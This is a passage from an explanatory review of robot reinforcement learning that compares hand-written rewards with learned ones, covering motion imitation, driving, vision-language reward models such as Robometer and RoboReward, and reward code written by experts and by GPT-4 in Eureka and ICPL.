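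The dog recording also supplied starting poses for training episodes, which makes dog-like gaits easier to find. The paper doesn't specify whether the policies with written style terms also started from these poses. Both kinds of policy ran on the real robot, but the energy comparison took place in simulation.

### Copying one motion exactly

An animator may want a character to perform one particular backflip, with every limb in the right place at the right time. For this job, the usual hand-specified reward is a motion tracking reward, and the best-known version is DeepMimic, from 2018. At each moment it compares the character with the matching frame of a recording:

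tracking reward = sum of wᵢ × e^−(αᵢ × errorᵢ²)

Each error measures one feature, such as the position of the body or the rotation of the joints, and the designer chooses its weight w and strictness α. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, for example, set α for the position of the robot's base so that an error of 10 centimetres leaves 89% of that term's reward, 30 centimetres leaves 37% and 60 centimetres leaves 2%. The reward is still hand-specified because the weights are not fitted to the recording.

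Peng and colleagues compared AMP with this kind of tracking on 20 motions by a simulated human, a T. rex and a dog. They measured how far the joints were from their positions in the recording, relative to the pelvis. Hand-written tracking was more accurate on 18 motions, and AMP was more accurate on the other two, a spin and a side-flip. The average error was about 6 centimetres for tracking and 10 for AMP. On running, the error was 2.8 centimetres for tracking and 7.5 for AMP, and on the backflip it was 7.6 and 15.0.

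The paper calls AMP's results "of comparable quality", which may be fair for how the motion looks. Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control*, describe their own adversarial method in similar terms. But AMP's error is 50% larger, so it is clearly less accurate. The comparison also somewhat favored AMP, because Peng and colleagues first stretched and compressed the motions in time to line them up.

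AMP is less accurate than a tracking reward because it rewards any short movement that resembles part of the recording, in any order. A character that was supposed to learn a front flip shuffled forwards instead, to avoid falling. A tracking reward compares the character with the recording at each moment, so shuffling while the recorded figure is upside down earns very little.

This looseness is an advantage for other goals. Peng and colleagues gave AMP 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, plus a hand-written reward for moving at a commanded speed. The character walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, without being told which clip to follow. When the data contained only walking, it never ran and couldn't reach the higher speeds. A learned style reward can therefore limit a policy when the task requires something the demonstrators didn't do.

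*Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its discriminator receives the list of errors between the character and the matching frame of the recording, as a tracking reward does. The only good example it is given is a list of zeros, meaning a perfect copy, and the bad examples are the policy's actual errors. The discriminator learns how to combine the errors and can shift its emphasis to those the policy still makes. People choose the features and the recording, but they don't set the weights.

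The next table gives the average position error in centimetres for some of the motions. Unlike the 2021 measure, this measure includes the position of the whole body and does not correct for timing.

| Motion | DeepMimic | AMP | Differential discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.9 | 13.2 | 0.9 |
| Run | 1.3 | 16.3 | 16.5 |
| Backflip | 11.1 | 26.7 | 6.2 |
| Cartwheel | 14.4 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Parkour vault | 22.3 | 21.4 | 3.0 |
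| Roll | 11.5 | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| 47 minutes of dance | 4.5 | 29.9 | 4.4 |

Of the experiment's 13 single clips, DeepMimic beats AMP on nine. The differential discriminator beats DeepMimic on seven, loses on five and ties on one. Because the differential discriminator and AMP are both adversarial, AMP's weakness was the lack of a frame-by-frame comparison, and hand-chosen weights were not essential to accuracy.

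DeepMimic normally ends an episode when the character's pose strays too far from the recording. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues switched that rule off because AMP can't use it, which put DeepMimic at a disadvantage in this test. About half of its training runs on the backflip and cartwheel then got stuck in poor solutions, which accounts for much of its error on those motions. The differential discriminator also got stuck. On the roll, its character lay down and got up again without rolling, and on a side-flip it just stood there.

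The result for running shows a practical advantage of written weights. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues suspect that their discriminator gives too little weight to the position of the whole body because it is only three numbers in a long list, and a penalty that keeps training stable prevents the network from giving those three much more influence. In a written reward, an engineer could raise the weight directly. But this tuning takes work, and the researchers had to retune DeepMimic's settings carefully when they moved from the human character to a simulated robot.

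### Written rewards that produce the demonstrations

Robot researchers often have no suitable motion recording, or only one that their robot can't physically reproduce. Some now train a policy with a hand-written reward, record its movements, and learn a style reward from them.

In *PALO*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2025) first trained an A1 robot to walk on flat ground while controlling its height and tilt, using hand-written style terms in the reward. They then used recordings of that policy as AMP's demonstrations for training on slopes, stairs and obstacles. In simulation, removing AMP made little difference on flat ground. On stairs and scattered obstacles, the robot without AMP collided repeatedly and almost never finished, while the robot with AMP completed every test.

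The effect is large, but it comes from five tests with a single random seed. The result does show that a learned reward can transfer good habits from easy ground to hard ground, even when a written reward first taught those habits. It doesn't show that expert-tuned terms fail on stairs, because the paper doesn't specify the reward for the robot without AMP.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues train two policies at once. The first learns to follow a recording of human motion, using a hand-specified tracking reward. The second learns a task, such as climbing onto a box, and a discriminator rewards it for moving like the first.

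The method is meant to fix a weakness in AMP. A human recording converted to a robot's proportions often contains impossible details, such as feet that slide or sink into the floor. A discriminator can use these details to distinguish the recording from the policy's movements, regardless of how natural those movements look. It then gives nearly all of the policy's movements a very low score, so the policy gets no useful signal about which attempts are better. Movements executed by a simulated robot don't have this problem, because they obey the simulator's physics.

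With only a minimal task reward, AMP failed to learn box climbing, and a robot trained with it to get up from the floor ended up bent over and propped on its head. The new method learned both tasks, and both worked on a real 42-kilogram humanoid. The humanoid climbed a 56-centimetre box after learning from a recording made for a 40-centimetre one. In a separate test on plain motion copying, the new method had a much smaller advantage over a well-tuned version of AMP, with lower errors on 7 of 12 clips.

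Both methods still used hand-written reward terms. For walking and stairs, Zhang, Luo and colleagues gave both methods extra terms, such as how high the feet lift and how long they stay on the ground. With these terms, AMP could learn the tasks too, though less well. In current practice, demonstrations usually replace some of the style terms and leave many penalties in place.

### Fitting a driving reward to human drivers

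Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to a car made by Volkswagen. The car's planner doesn't use a trained policy. Several times along each journey it generates a large set of possible trajectories, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. It scores them all and drives the best one that satisfies a set of fixed constraints. The reward is a weighted sum of features that engineers wrote, such as distance from the centre of the lane:

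reward = −(θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …)

Experts normally tune the weights θ by hand. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as tedious, and they instead fitted the weights to recordings of a human driver. Like Palan and colleagues, they assumed that a trajectory's probability is proportional to e^reward. With only two trajectories to choose from, this assumption gives the Bradley-Terry formula for preference labels, but a driver chooses among all the trajectories the planner can generate.

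The fitting procedure compares the human's features with their probability-weighted average over the planner's trajectories. If the planner's trajectories stray further from the centre of the lane than the human did, the procedure raises the weight on that feature. This penalises straying more heavily and makes trajectories nearer the centre more likely. The procedure keeps adjusting the weights of all the features in this way until the planner's averages match the human's values.

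Rosbach and colleagues recorded the demonstrations with a prototype car in a city. They switched off the recognition of other road users, so the experiment covers only static surroundings. They measured how closely the planner's chosen trajectories resembled the human's, once with learned weights and once with weights tuned by an expert. The learned weights produced the closer match, and the team reports the same advantage in real-world tests.

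This measure favours the learned weights, because they were fitted to make the car drive like the human. An expert may have tuned the car to be comfortable or cautious, and would score worse wherever the human's driving was neither. Passengers may also want a gentler ride than a human driver would give them, as work cited by Palan and colleagues suggests. A better test would have passengers compare rides without knowing which weights the car was using.

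A carmaker that wants human-like driving can still use recordings to replace much of the manual tuning, and can fit separate weights for different driving environments. Rosbach and colleagues say their method needs no "prior domain knowledge", but this applies only to the weights, because engineers had already chosen the features and built the constraints that keep the car safe.

### Learning the weights or the whole function

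Rosbach and colleagues learned only the weights, whereas AMP learns the function itself. Fitting weights lets engineers read the result. If the car drives too close to the kerb, they can look up the weight on distance from the road's edge and change it. But no setting of the weights can reward something that none of the features measures. If Escontrela and colleagues had fitted the weights of Rudin's 13 terms to the dog's motion, they might have got a heavier torque penalty, but they would still have had no term for mechanical power.

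However, better weighting alone may achieve a lot. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues also compared their differential discriminator with a hand-tuned reward from the same work by Rudin, using a simulated Go1 walking robot and no animal data. The discriminator received 12 written objectives, including the steering commands, and learned how to combine them. The resulting robot followed speed commands slightly less well than the one trained on the hand-tuned reward. But its body was steadier, its joints moved more smoothly, and it took longer strides, while the other robot shuffled and jittered.

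Some of the apparent benefit of demonstrations in the dog result may come from replacing fixed weights with ones that adapt during training. The Go1 experiment can't show how much, because it didn't report energy use. Its reward also falls outside the usual definition of a learned reward, because the discriminator was trained only on the policy's own errors and a target that people wrote.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, tested the opposite case, keeping the features and data fixed and changing only the form of the reward. They trained a simulated humanoid, the G1, to walk and then pushed it hard enough to change its speed by 3 metres per second. The reference data came from an optimiser, not from people or animals. It had computed efficient walking and running motions from a simplified physical model of the robot's momentum and the forces under its feet.

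Lee and colleagues turned these data into a reward in two ways, using either a formula that measures how far the robot's recent movement is from the average for each reference motion or a discriminator. They also trained an AMP policy, which used joint positions and speeds derived from the same motions, and a policy with no reference data. The table shows how often each robot stayed on its feet after a push.

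| Reward added to the task reward | Robots still standing |
|---|---|
| No reference data | 5.5% |
| Formula on momentum and forces | 14.1% |
| AMP on joint movements | 73.4% |
| Discriminator on momentum and forces | 91.4% |

The gap between 14.1% and 91.4% is the clearest evidence in this area that the form of a reward can matter, since the two policies had the same data and features. But the formula was a weak baseline that Lee and colleagues built for the comparison. It compares the robot with an average over many moments of a stride, and the average of a left step and a right step isn't a step. A formula that found the closest matching moment, or tracked the motion frame by frame as DeepMimic does, might have done far better.

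The discriminator was also very sensitive to the inputs that researchers chose for it. When Lee and colleagues removed the two inputs that record which feet are touching the ground, the success rate fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. When they gave the discriminator the last four time steps instead of eight, the rate fell to 49.2%, and with sixteen it fell to 33.6%. All three figures are well below AMP's, so most of the advantage depended on finding the right inputs, which itself took trial and error.

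## Programmed success checks against learned visual rewards in robot manipulation

Engineers can compute most of a walking robot's style terms from the sensors in its joints, but the reward for a robot arm usually depends on an object. Checking "open the middle drawer" requires the drawer's position, and checking "put the pen in the cup" requires the positions of both objects. In a simulator, a program can read these positions at every step. A real arm has camera images instead, so someone has to add sensors, build a tracking system, or watch and score every attempt. Some goals are hard to write down even in a simulator. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding from the positions of simulated particles whether a cloth is properly folded.

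The alternative is a reward model built on a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text. The reward model receives the instruction and a video of the attempt and returns a score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means no visible change towards the goal, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means the final state satisfies everything in the instruction.

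Most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations, which teach a model little about failure, so Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to "clean the pot on the stove", so the video scored a 1. They also cut videos short so the task looked half done. Adding real attempts that people had scored gave them about 45,000 training examples. On 2,831 test examples checked by people, their larger model was off by 0.67 levels on average, compared with 0.91 for Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

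### Progress scores and yes/no scores

Lee and colleagues chose the five-level scale after an experiment in Robomimic, a simulator for robot arms. They used reinforcement learning to improve a policy already trained on demonstrations, testing each reward on three tasks with three runs per reward. One reward was hand-specified, the simulator's own success check. For the other three, they labelled episodes with the simulator's ground truth and trained a vision-language model to predict the labels from video. One model predicted success or failure, one predicted progress as a number between 0 and 1, and one predicted progress in five levels.

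In the learning curves, both progress models did nearly as well as the programmed check, and the yes/no model did much worse. The programmed check was itself a yes/no reward, so the format alone can't explain the result. A more likely reason is that a yes/no model that misjudges a near miss gets the entire reward wrong, while a five-level model may be off by only one level. Because the labels were synthetic, the gap shows only how much performance was lost when the models learned to copy them.

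The researchers also trained policies on reward models of varying accuracy, including an untuned one and several saved partway through tuning. More accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Because the models ranged from untuned to fully tuned, the correlation is better evidence that a poor reward model hurts than that a small gain in accuracy helps.

They then trained policies on a real WidowX arm for two tasks the reward model had not seen. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

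| Reward used for training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person judging each attempt | 75% | 90% |

The reference reward in this experiment came from a person who watched each attempt and scored it 1 for success and 0 otherwise, not from a programmed check. RoboReward recovered much of the benefit of these human scores, though with 20 trials the difference between 50% and 75% is only five successes.

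### Opening the wrong drawer

A rising success rate can hide a problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open, and as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further.

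One reward came from Robometer, a reward model that looks at eight frames of the attempt and estimates the probability of success at the last one. Luo and colleagues compared it with a reward they call Completion, which is a formula:

Completion = final opening of the middle drawer ÷ 54 mm, limited to the range 0 to 1

At the end of each attempt, the program reads from the simulator how far the drawer is open and gives a single reward. A drawer that ends 27 millimetres open receives 0.5. Completion is therefore a hand-specified reward that gives partial credit as well as checking for success.

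Every training run started from the same demonstration-trained policy, which succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made the wrong-object error in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points. The last column counts every attempt that opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres, including successful ones.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer pulled open |
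|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |

Under Robometer, the policy learned to open the wrong drawer about as fast as the right one. The success rate doesn't capture this, and judged by it alone, all three rewards appear to work. After further runs, with eight per reward, Robometer's policies still had 8.3 points more wrong-object failures and 4.5 points fewer successes than Completion's. The success comparison favours Completion, because its formula gives full reward at the success threshold. The upper drawer does not appear in the formula, so the last column is a fairer test.

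Robometer also looks good on the usual check of a reward model. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-object failure, this drops to 54%, close to chance. The overall figure is high mainly because 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to score low.

Luo and colleagues explain the training result with a formula for the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β:

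new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of e^(score/β)

Robometer's average score on the starting policy's attempts was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. If β is 0.5 and every attempt gets its group's average score, the formula multiplies the three groups' shares by 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43. After rescaling to 100%, successes rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. The real policies ended at about 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures. Attempts on the wrong drawer can become more common even when the reward model scores the right drawer higher, as long as it scores the wrong drawer above the average attempt.

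The explanation also lets researchers predict the effects of training from the starting policy's attempts alone. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position. When the decoy was a similar colour, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. This is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, although both tasks are simple and come from one research group.

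### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, without further training, in a physical copy of the simulated scene. The main study had 120 rounds. In each round, they ran the starting policy, a Robometer policy and a Completion policy once each, in random order. They tested three separately trained policies for each reward, with 40 trials per policy.

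| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

Before the first trial, the researchers decided to subtract the Completion policies' wrong-object rate from the Robometer policies' rate, and to count the effect as present only if the whole 95% interval for the difference was above zero. The difference was 14.2 percentage points, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0. In 26 rounds only the Robometer policy made the wrong-object error, and in 9 rounds only the Completion policy did (p = 0.006).

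The criterion covered the wrong-object rate and not success, where the 2.5-point gap is well within the noise. The study also doesn't solve the practical problem of written rewards. The program calculated Completion in the simulator, and the real arm only carried out the policy learned there, so an engineer who wanted to train on the physical cabinet would still need a way to measure the drawer.

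A camera can supply enough information to avoid the error. Luo and colleagues started from a different policy and used a small classifier as the reward, with only features from the policy's cameras as input. They had trained the classifier on 384 attempts at this task, which the simulator labelled as successes or failures. Success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures fell slightly. A version of Completion that rewarded progress at every step raised success by 13.3 points, with a similar small fall in wrong-object failures. This learned reward matched the hand-written one, but it needed a programmed check to produce its labels. On a physical robot, people would have to label the attempts.

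The classifier's good result also qualifies what Lee and colleagues found about yes/no rewards. Although its labels were yes or no, its reward was a probability, so an attempt whose success was uncertain could receive a partial reward.

General reward models seem to lack training on failures in which a robot performs the requested action on the wrong object in the scene, and Luo and colleagues recommend including such examples. The altered instructions in RoboReward's data were meant to make the model sensitive to the wording, but it also rewarded actions on the wrong drawer.

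They also found a repair that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again, and passes them to Robometer. If the policy opened an upper drawer that the instruction didn't name, the drawer looks untouched in the new images and the attempt earns little reward. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as Completion. On the real arm, the resulting policies made the wrong-object error in 10.8% of trials. But the repair has to read and reset the simulator's record of every object, and visual rewards were supposed to remove the need for that access.

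### Adding learned progress to a success check

Robometer was the entire reward in the drawer experiment. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, instead keep a plain success reward and add a learned estimate of progress, which runs from 0 to 1:

reward = success reward + γ × (progress after the step) − (progress before the step)

Here γ is a discount slightly below 1, so later rewards count slightly less. With γ = 0.998, a step that raises progress from 0.40 to 0.50 adds about 0.10 to the reward, and dropping the object so that progress falls from 0.50 to 0.20 subtracts about 0.30. The method sets progress to zero when an episode ends, so the discounted learned terms over a whole episode always add up to minus the starting progress, whatever the robot did in between. The success reward alone therefore determines which policy is best, and the robot can't gain in the long run by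 exploiting errors in the progress model. Those errors can still slow training.

Such errors are common because most progress models learn from timestamps. The midpoint of a successful demonstration is labeled 50% progress, so progress never falls in the training data, but a robot that is still learning drops things. Nie and colleagues added recordings in which people and a language model had marked where the robot stalled, moved further from finishing the task, or recovered. The training rule only requires the score after a drop to be lower than the score before it, so nobody had to decide how much progress a dropped cup represents.

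The method was tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in four groups of ten. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed success check | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| Success check plus Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| Success check plus Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

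The only hand-specified reward in this comparison was a bare success check, and the learned rewards were added to it. Event2Reward raised average success by 18 points. Robometer, which Nie and colleagues had adapted to each group of tasks with the same 200 recordings as Event2Reward, helped in two groups and hurt in the other two. No policy was trained on a dense hand-written reward, such as one with a term for the distance between gripper and object, so the experiment can't show whether a learned progress reward is better than partial credit that an engineer writes.

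On four of the LIBERO-10 tasks, the researchers compared their marked events with preference labels. Average success during training was 36.7% when they added the marked events to the timestamps, 19.4% when they added preferences between whole attempts, and 19.6% with timestamps alone. The preference model was accurate, picking the successful attempt in 95% of unseen pairs. But a preference between two whole attempts doesn't show when the cup fell, and step-by-step rewards depend on that timing.

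Nie and colleagues also trained real Franka arms for 30 minutes per run. On three precise insertion tasks, such as plugging in a network cable, success reached 60.0% with Event2Reward, 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with the success reward alone. On three easier tasks the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%. A person, rather than a programmed check, judged success in all of these runs. Marking the events for a new task took about a minute, but people had already annotated more than 70,000 recordings for the general model.

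### Learning 75 tasks from scratch

Most of the experiments so far began with a policy or demonstrations that already provided some information about the task. Zhang and colleagues started from scratch on 75 simulated tasks and did include the dense written rewards that the benchmarks' developers supply. The table shows average scores in percent. For SoftGym, which covers cloth, rope and water, the score measures performance rather than success rate.

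| Reward | Meta-World (50 tasks) | ManiSkill (19) | SoftGym (6) | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' written reward | 81.8 | 31.0 | 57.7 | 67.0 |
| Success reward only | 7.5 | 3.2 | 37.2 | 8.8 |
| Robometer | 5.5 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| RoboReward | 9.1 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Step rewards, programmed check | 68.3 | 42.6 | 31.2 | 58.8 |
| Step rewards, visual check | 53.5 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 49.0 |

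The best of five learned progress rewards, a model called SOLE-R1, averaged 11.8%, far below the developers' hand-written rewards. Rewarding success alone averaged 8.8%, which beat the other four learned rewards but was still very low because an untrained arm rarely succeeds by accident. Most of the hand-written rewards' advantage here comes from partial credit based on exact object positions.

The visual models were also tested under unfavorable conditions. Lee and colleagues built RoboReward to judge finished attempts by real robots, but here it scored simulated images every ten steps, without any adaptation to the tasks. Its 50% and 80% results on the WidowX arm came when it was used as designed, with a policy that already had some skill.

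The last two rows of the table show Zhang and colleagues' own method, which divides each task into steps. To push an object with a stick, for example, the arm must reach the stick, lift it, touch the object with it, and push the object to the target. Each step has its own dense reward, which is active only during that step. When a check confirms the step is complete, the arm gets a one-off bonus and the next step's reward becomes active. A language model wrote the step rewards as code that reads the simulator's state, so they are hand-specified in form. It could revise them up to five times after seeing training results, an opportunity the visual reward models didn't have.

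Activating one step's reward at a time, rather than all of them at once, raised the policies' average from 42.8% to 67.8% on a subset of tasks. Both versions used the same reward terms and told the policy which step it was on.

The two versions of the check are the closest this experiment comes to directly comparing programmed and visual judgments of success. In one, a rule based on object positions decides whether a step is complete. In the other, a rule flags a step as possibly complete, and a vision-language model confirms or rejects that from images. Both versions use the same dense rewards. The programmed check scored higher overall (58.8% to 49.0%), but the visual check scored higher with cloth and rope (31.5% to 27.0%) and with liquids (51.9% to 39.5%), where completion is hard to express as a distance. The developers' own written rewards scored higher than both checks on these materials,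 at 50.0% with cloth and rope and 73.0% with liquids.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the check in Meta-World to see which kind does the most damage. With no errors, policies succeeded 94.0% of the time. When the check wrongly rejected 30% of completed task steps, success fell to 66.0%, and when it wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete ones, success fell to 21.8%. After a wrong rejection the arm can try again, but a wrong acceptance gives the bonus and moves the reward on to a step the arm isn't ready for. Querying the visual model more often also lowered success in Meta-World, from 31.4% with a query every 128 steps to 12.7% with one every 16, probably because each extra query is another chance for a wrong acceptance.

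## Reward code written by experts and by language models

On the 75 manipulation tasks, the benchmark developers' dense written rewards did best, but the comparison used only the finished versions. Experts usually design such rewards by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does and change the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

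### Thirty experts and a reward of four numbers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write a reward for a tiny task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it.

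The participants, mostly graduate students with training in reinforcement learning, had an hour and knew the goal. Even so, 97% added shaping. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy under the submitted reward fell short of the goal for 53% of participants, compared with 17% when the corners were adjacent.

The main cause was that people ranked the four states by how good each one seemed, without adding up the reward over time. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. If the food is nine steps from the water, the agent on a lucky trip earns 2.7 on the way there, about 10 while eating until thirst returns, and −9 on the way back. That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Standing at the water and drinking earns 0.3 on most steps, so the best policy under this reward never eats.

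This result is weaker evidence for learned rewards than it looks, because the goal was easy to write down. The participants went wrong by adding guidance the algorithms didn't need. But an algorithm training a robot arm often needs such guidance, so the same mistake is harder to avoid there.

Experts also overfitted their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice when Booth and colleagues retrained both with standard algorithms. One person dropped a reward that scored 138,092 and submitted one that scored 1,031. This was a harsh test, because participants expected their reward to run with their own algorithm and settings. But a larger experiment without participants supports the same conclusion. The researchers ranked 5,196 versions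 of the four numbers by how well a simple algorithm learned from them, then changed the discount on later rewards and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. A comparison between a written and a learned reward could therefore have a different result with another algorithm.

### Arithmetic checks on driving rewards

Published rewards have serious faults too. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. For nine of the papers, they could calculate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for one that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the crash earns the higher total. This can happen when the points for progress outweigh the penalty for a collision.

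A second check asks how many crashes a reward tolerates. Suppose a completed one-kilometre trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns −90 and staying parked earns 0. Nine completed trips then cancel out one crash, so driving is worthwhile for any car that covers more than 9.5 kilometres per crash. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious of them would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where road standards don't apply.)

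A heavy crash penalty may teach an unskilled car never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded driving habits instead of outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that described their design process used trial and error.

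The review shows that experts write bad rewards even in a field where mistakes could kill people, but it includes no learned rewards for comparison. Finding these faults took only arithmetic. The same checks work on a reward model, since anyone can compare its total scores for two trips, but a fault in a neural network is harder to repair.

### A language model in the designer's place

Language models can now do the trial and error. The best-known early system is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built on GPT-4. It works in a loop:

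1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward that runs without errors.
3. A program scores the policies with a given measure of success, such as whether the hand turned the cup, and keeps the best reward.
4. GPT-4 reads that reward's code along with statistics on how each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

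The policy can't learn from a reward term whose value never changes, so the next version of the reward can rescale or drop that term. Without statistics on the terms' values, Eureka's performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Eureka runs five rounds per search and repeats the search five times, producing up to 400 rewards per task.

The paper reports that Eureka outperformed the benchmark designers' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% includes ties, because the detailed results count 24 tasks on which Eureka did as well or better. The benchmarks' developers had tuned the training settings together with the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka benefited from selecting its rewards by the same measure used in the final comparison, and from trying 400 versions, which it is unlikely any human designer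 had done.

The result also doesn't hold everywhere. On the 75 manipulation tasks, the developers' rewards beat those that a language model had written and revised.

Starting Eureka from the human reward worked better than using either alone on every task tested. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. The Hungry Thirsty participants had the same difficulty.

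### Preferences that rewrite code against preferences that train a network

Eureka needs a measure of success before it starts, so it doesn't work for goals that people can only recognise by sight. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the measure with human preferences. In ICPL, short for in-context preference learning, the preferences go into the language model's prompt and the model's parameters stay fixed.

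In each round, GPT-4 writes six reward functions and the system trains a policy on each. A person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the code for both, their training statistics and a description of how earlier winners differed, and writes six more. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the other five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners at the end takes four more, for a total of 49.

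The experiments compared ICPL with three methods that train a reward network on preference labels, much as Christiano and colleagues did. These methods received between 49 and 15,000 synthetic labels. ICPL's choices were also synthetic, taken from each task's measure of success. All methods reached the maximum score on two easy balancing tasks. The table shows scores for the other seven tasks. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks. Each reward-network figure is the best result from the three methods.

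| Task | Network, 49 labels | Network, 15,000 labels | Code without feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover a quadcopter | −1.07 | −0.23 | −0.041 | −0.020 |
| Steer a robot dog | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.016 | −0.007 |
| Run (Ant) | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Run (humanoid) | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Open a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turn an object (Shadow Hand) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
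| Turn an object (Allegro Hand) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

ICPL beat networks trained on about 300 times as many labels, but most of its lead comes from knowledge GPT-4 had before it received any preferences. The "code without feedback" column gives the score for the best of 30 rewards GPT-4 wrote without preferences, and this also beat every network score in the table. With 1,500 labels, one network matched this code on the Ant, scoring 9.36. GPT-4 had a description of the task and the simulator's code, while the networks had to learn the goal from labels alone. Adding preferences improved GPT-4's results by a useful amount on the Ant and the Shadow Hand, and by little or nothing on the cabinet and the Allegro Hand.

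The scoring helped ICPL as well. Its figures are the best of 150 trained policies (five experiments with 30 each), while a network's figure is the best of five. That can't explain a gap as wide as 13.23 to 0.32. The networks may have been weaker than usual, though, because they were trained on comparisons of whole episodes of different lengths. Short clips had been important to the original method's success. Yu and colleagues tried cutting the episodes into equal segments, but it didn't work.

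Five volunteers also made the choices for ICPL on five of the tasks, this time with GPT-4o writing the rewards. ICPL did as well with their choices as with synthetic ones, or slightly worse. On the Ant it reached 11.1 with the volunteers' choices, compared with 12.0 with synthetic choices and 9.4 for code without feedback. On the humanoid and the Allegro Hand, the volunteers' choices made almost no difference. The experiment left out the robot dog because viewers couldn't tell from a video whether it was following its commands. Nobody gave the networks human labels, so the evidence that ICPL beats them comes entirely from synthetic ones.

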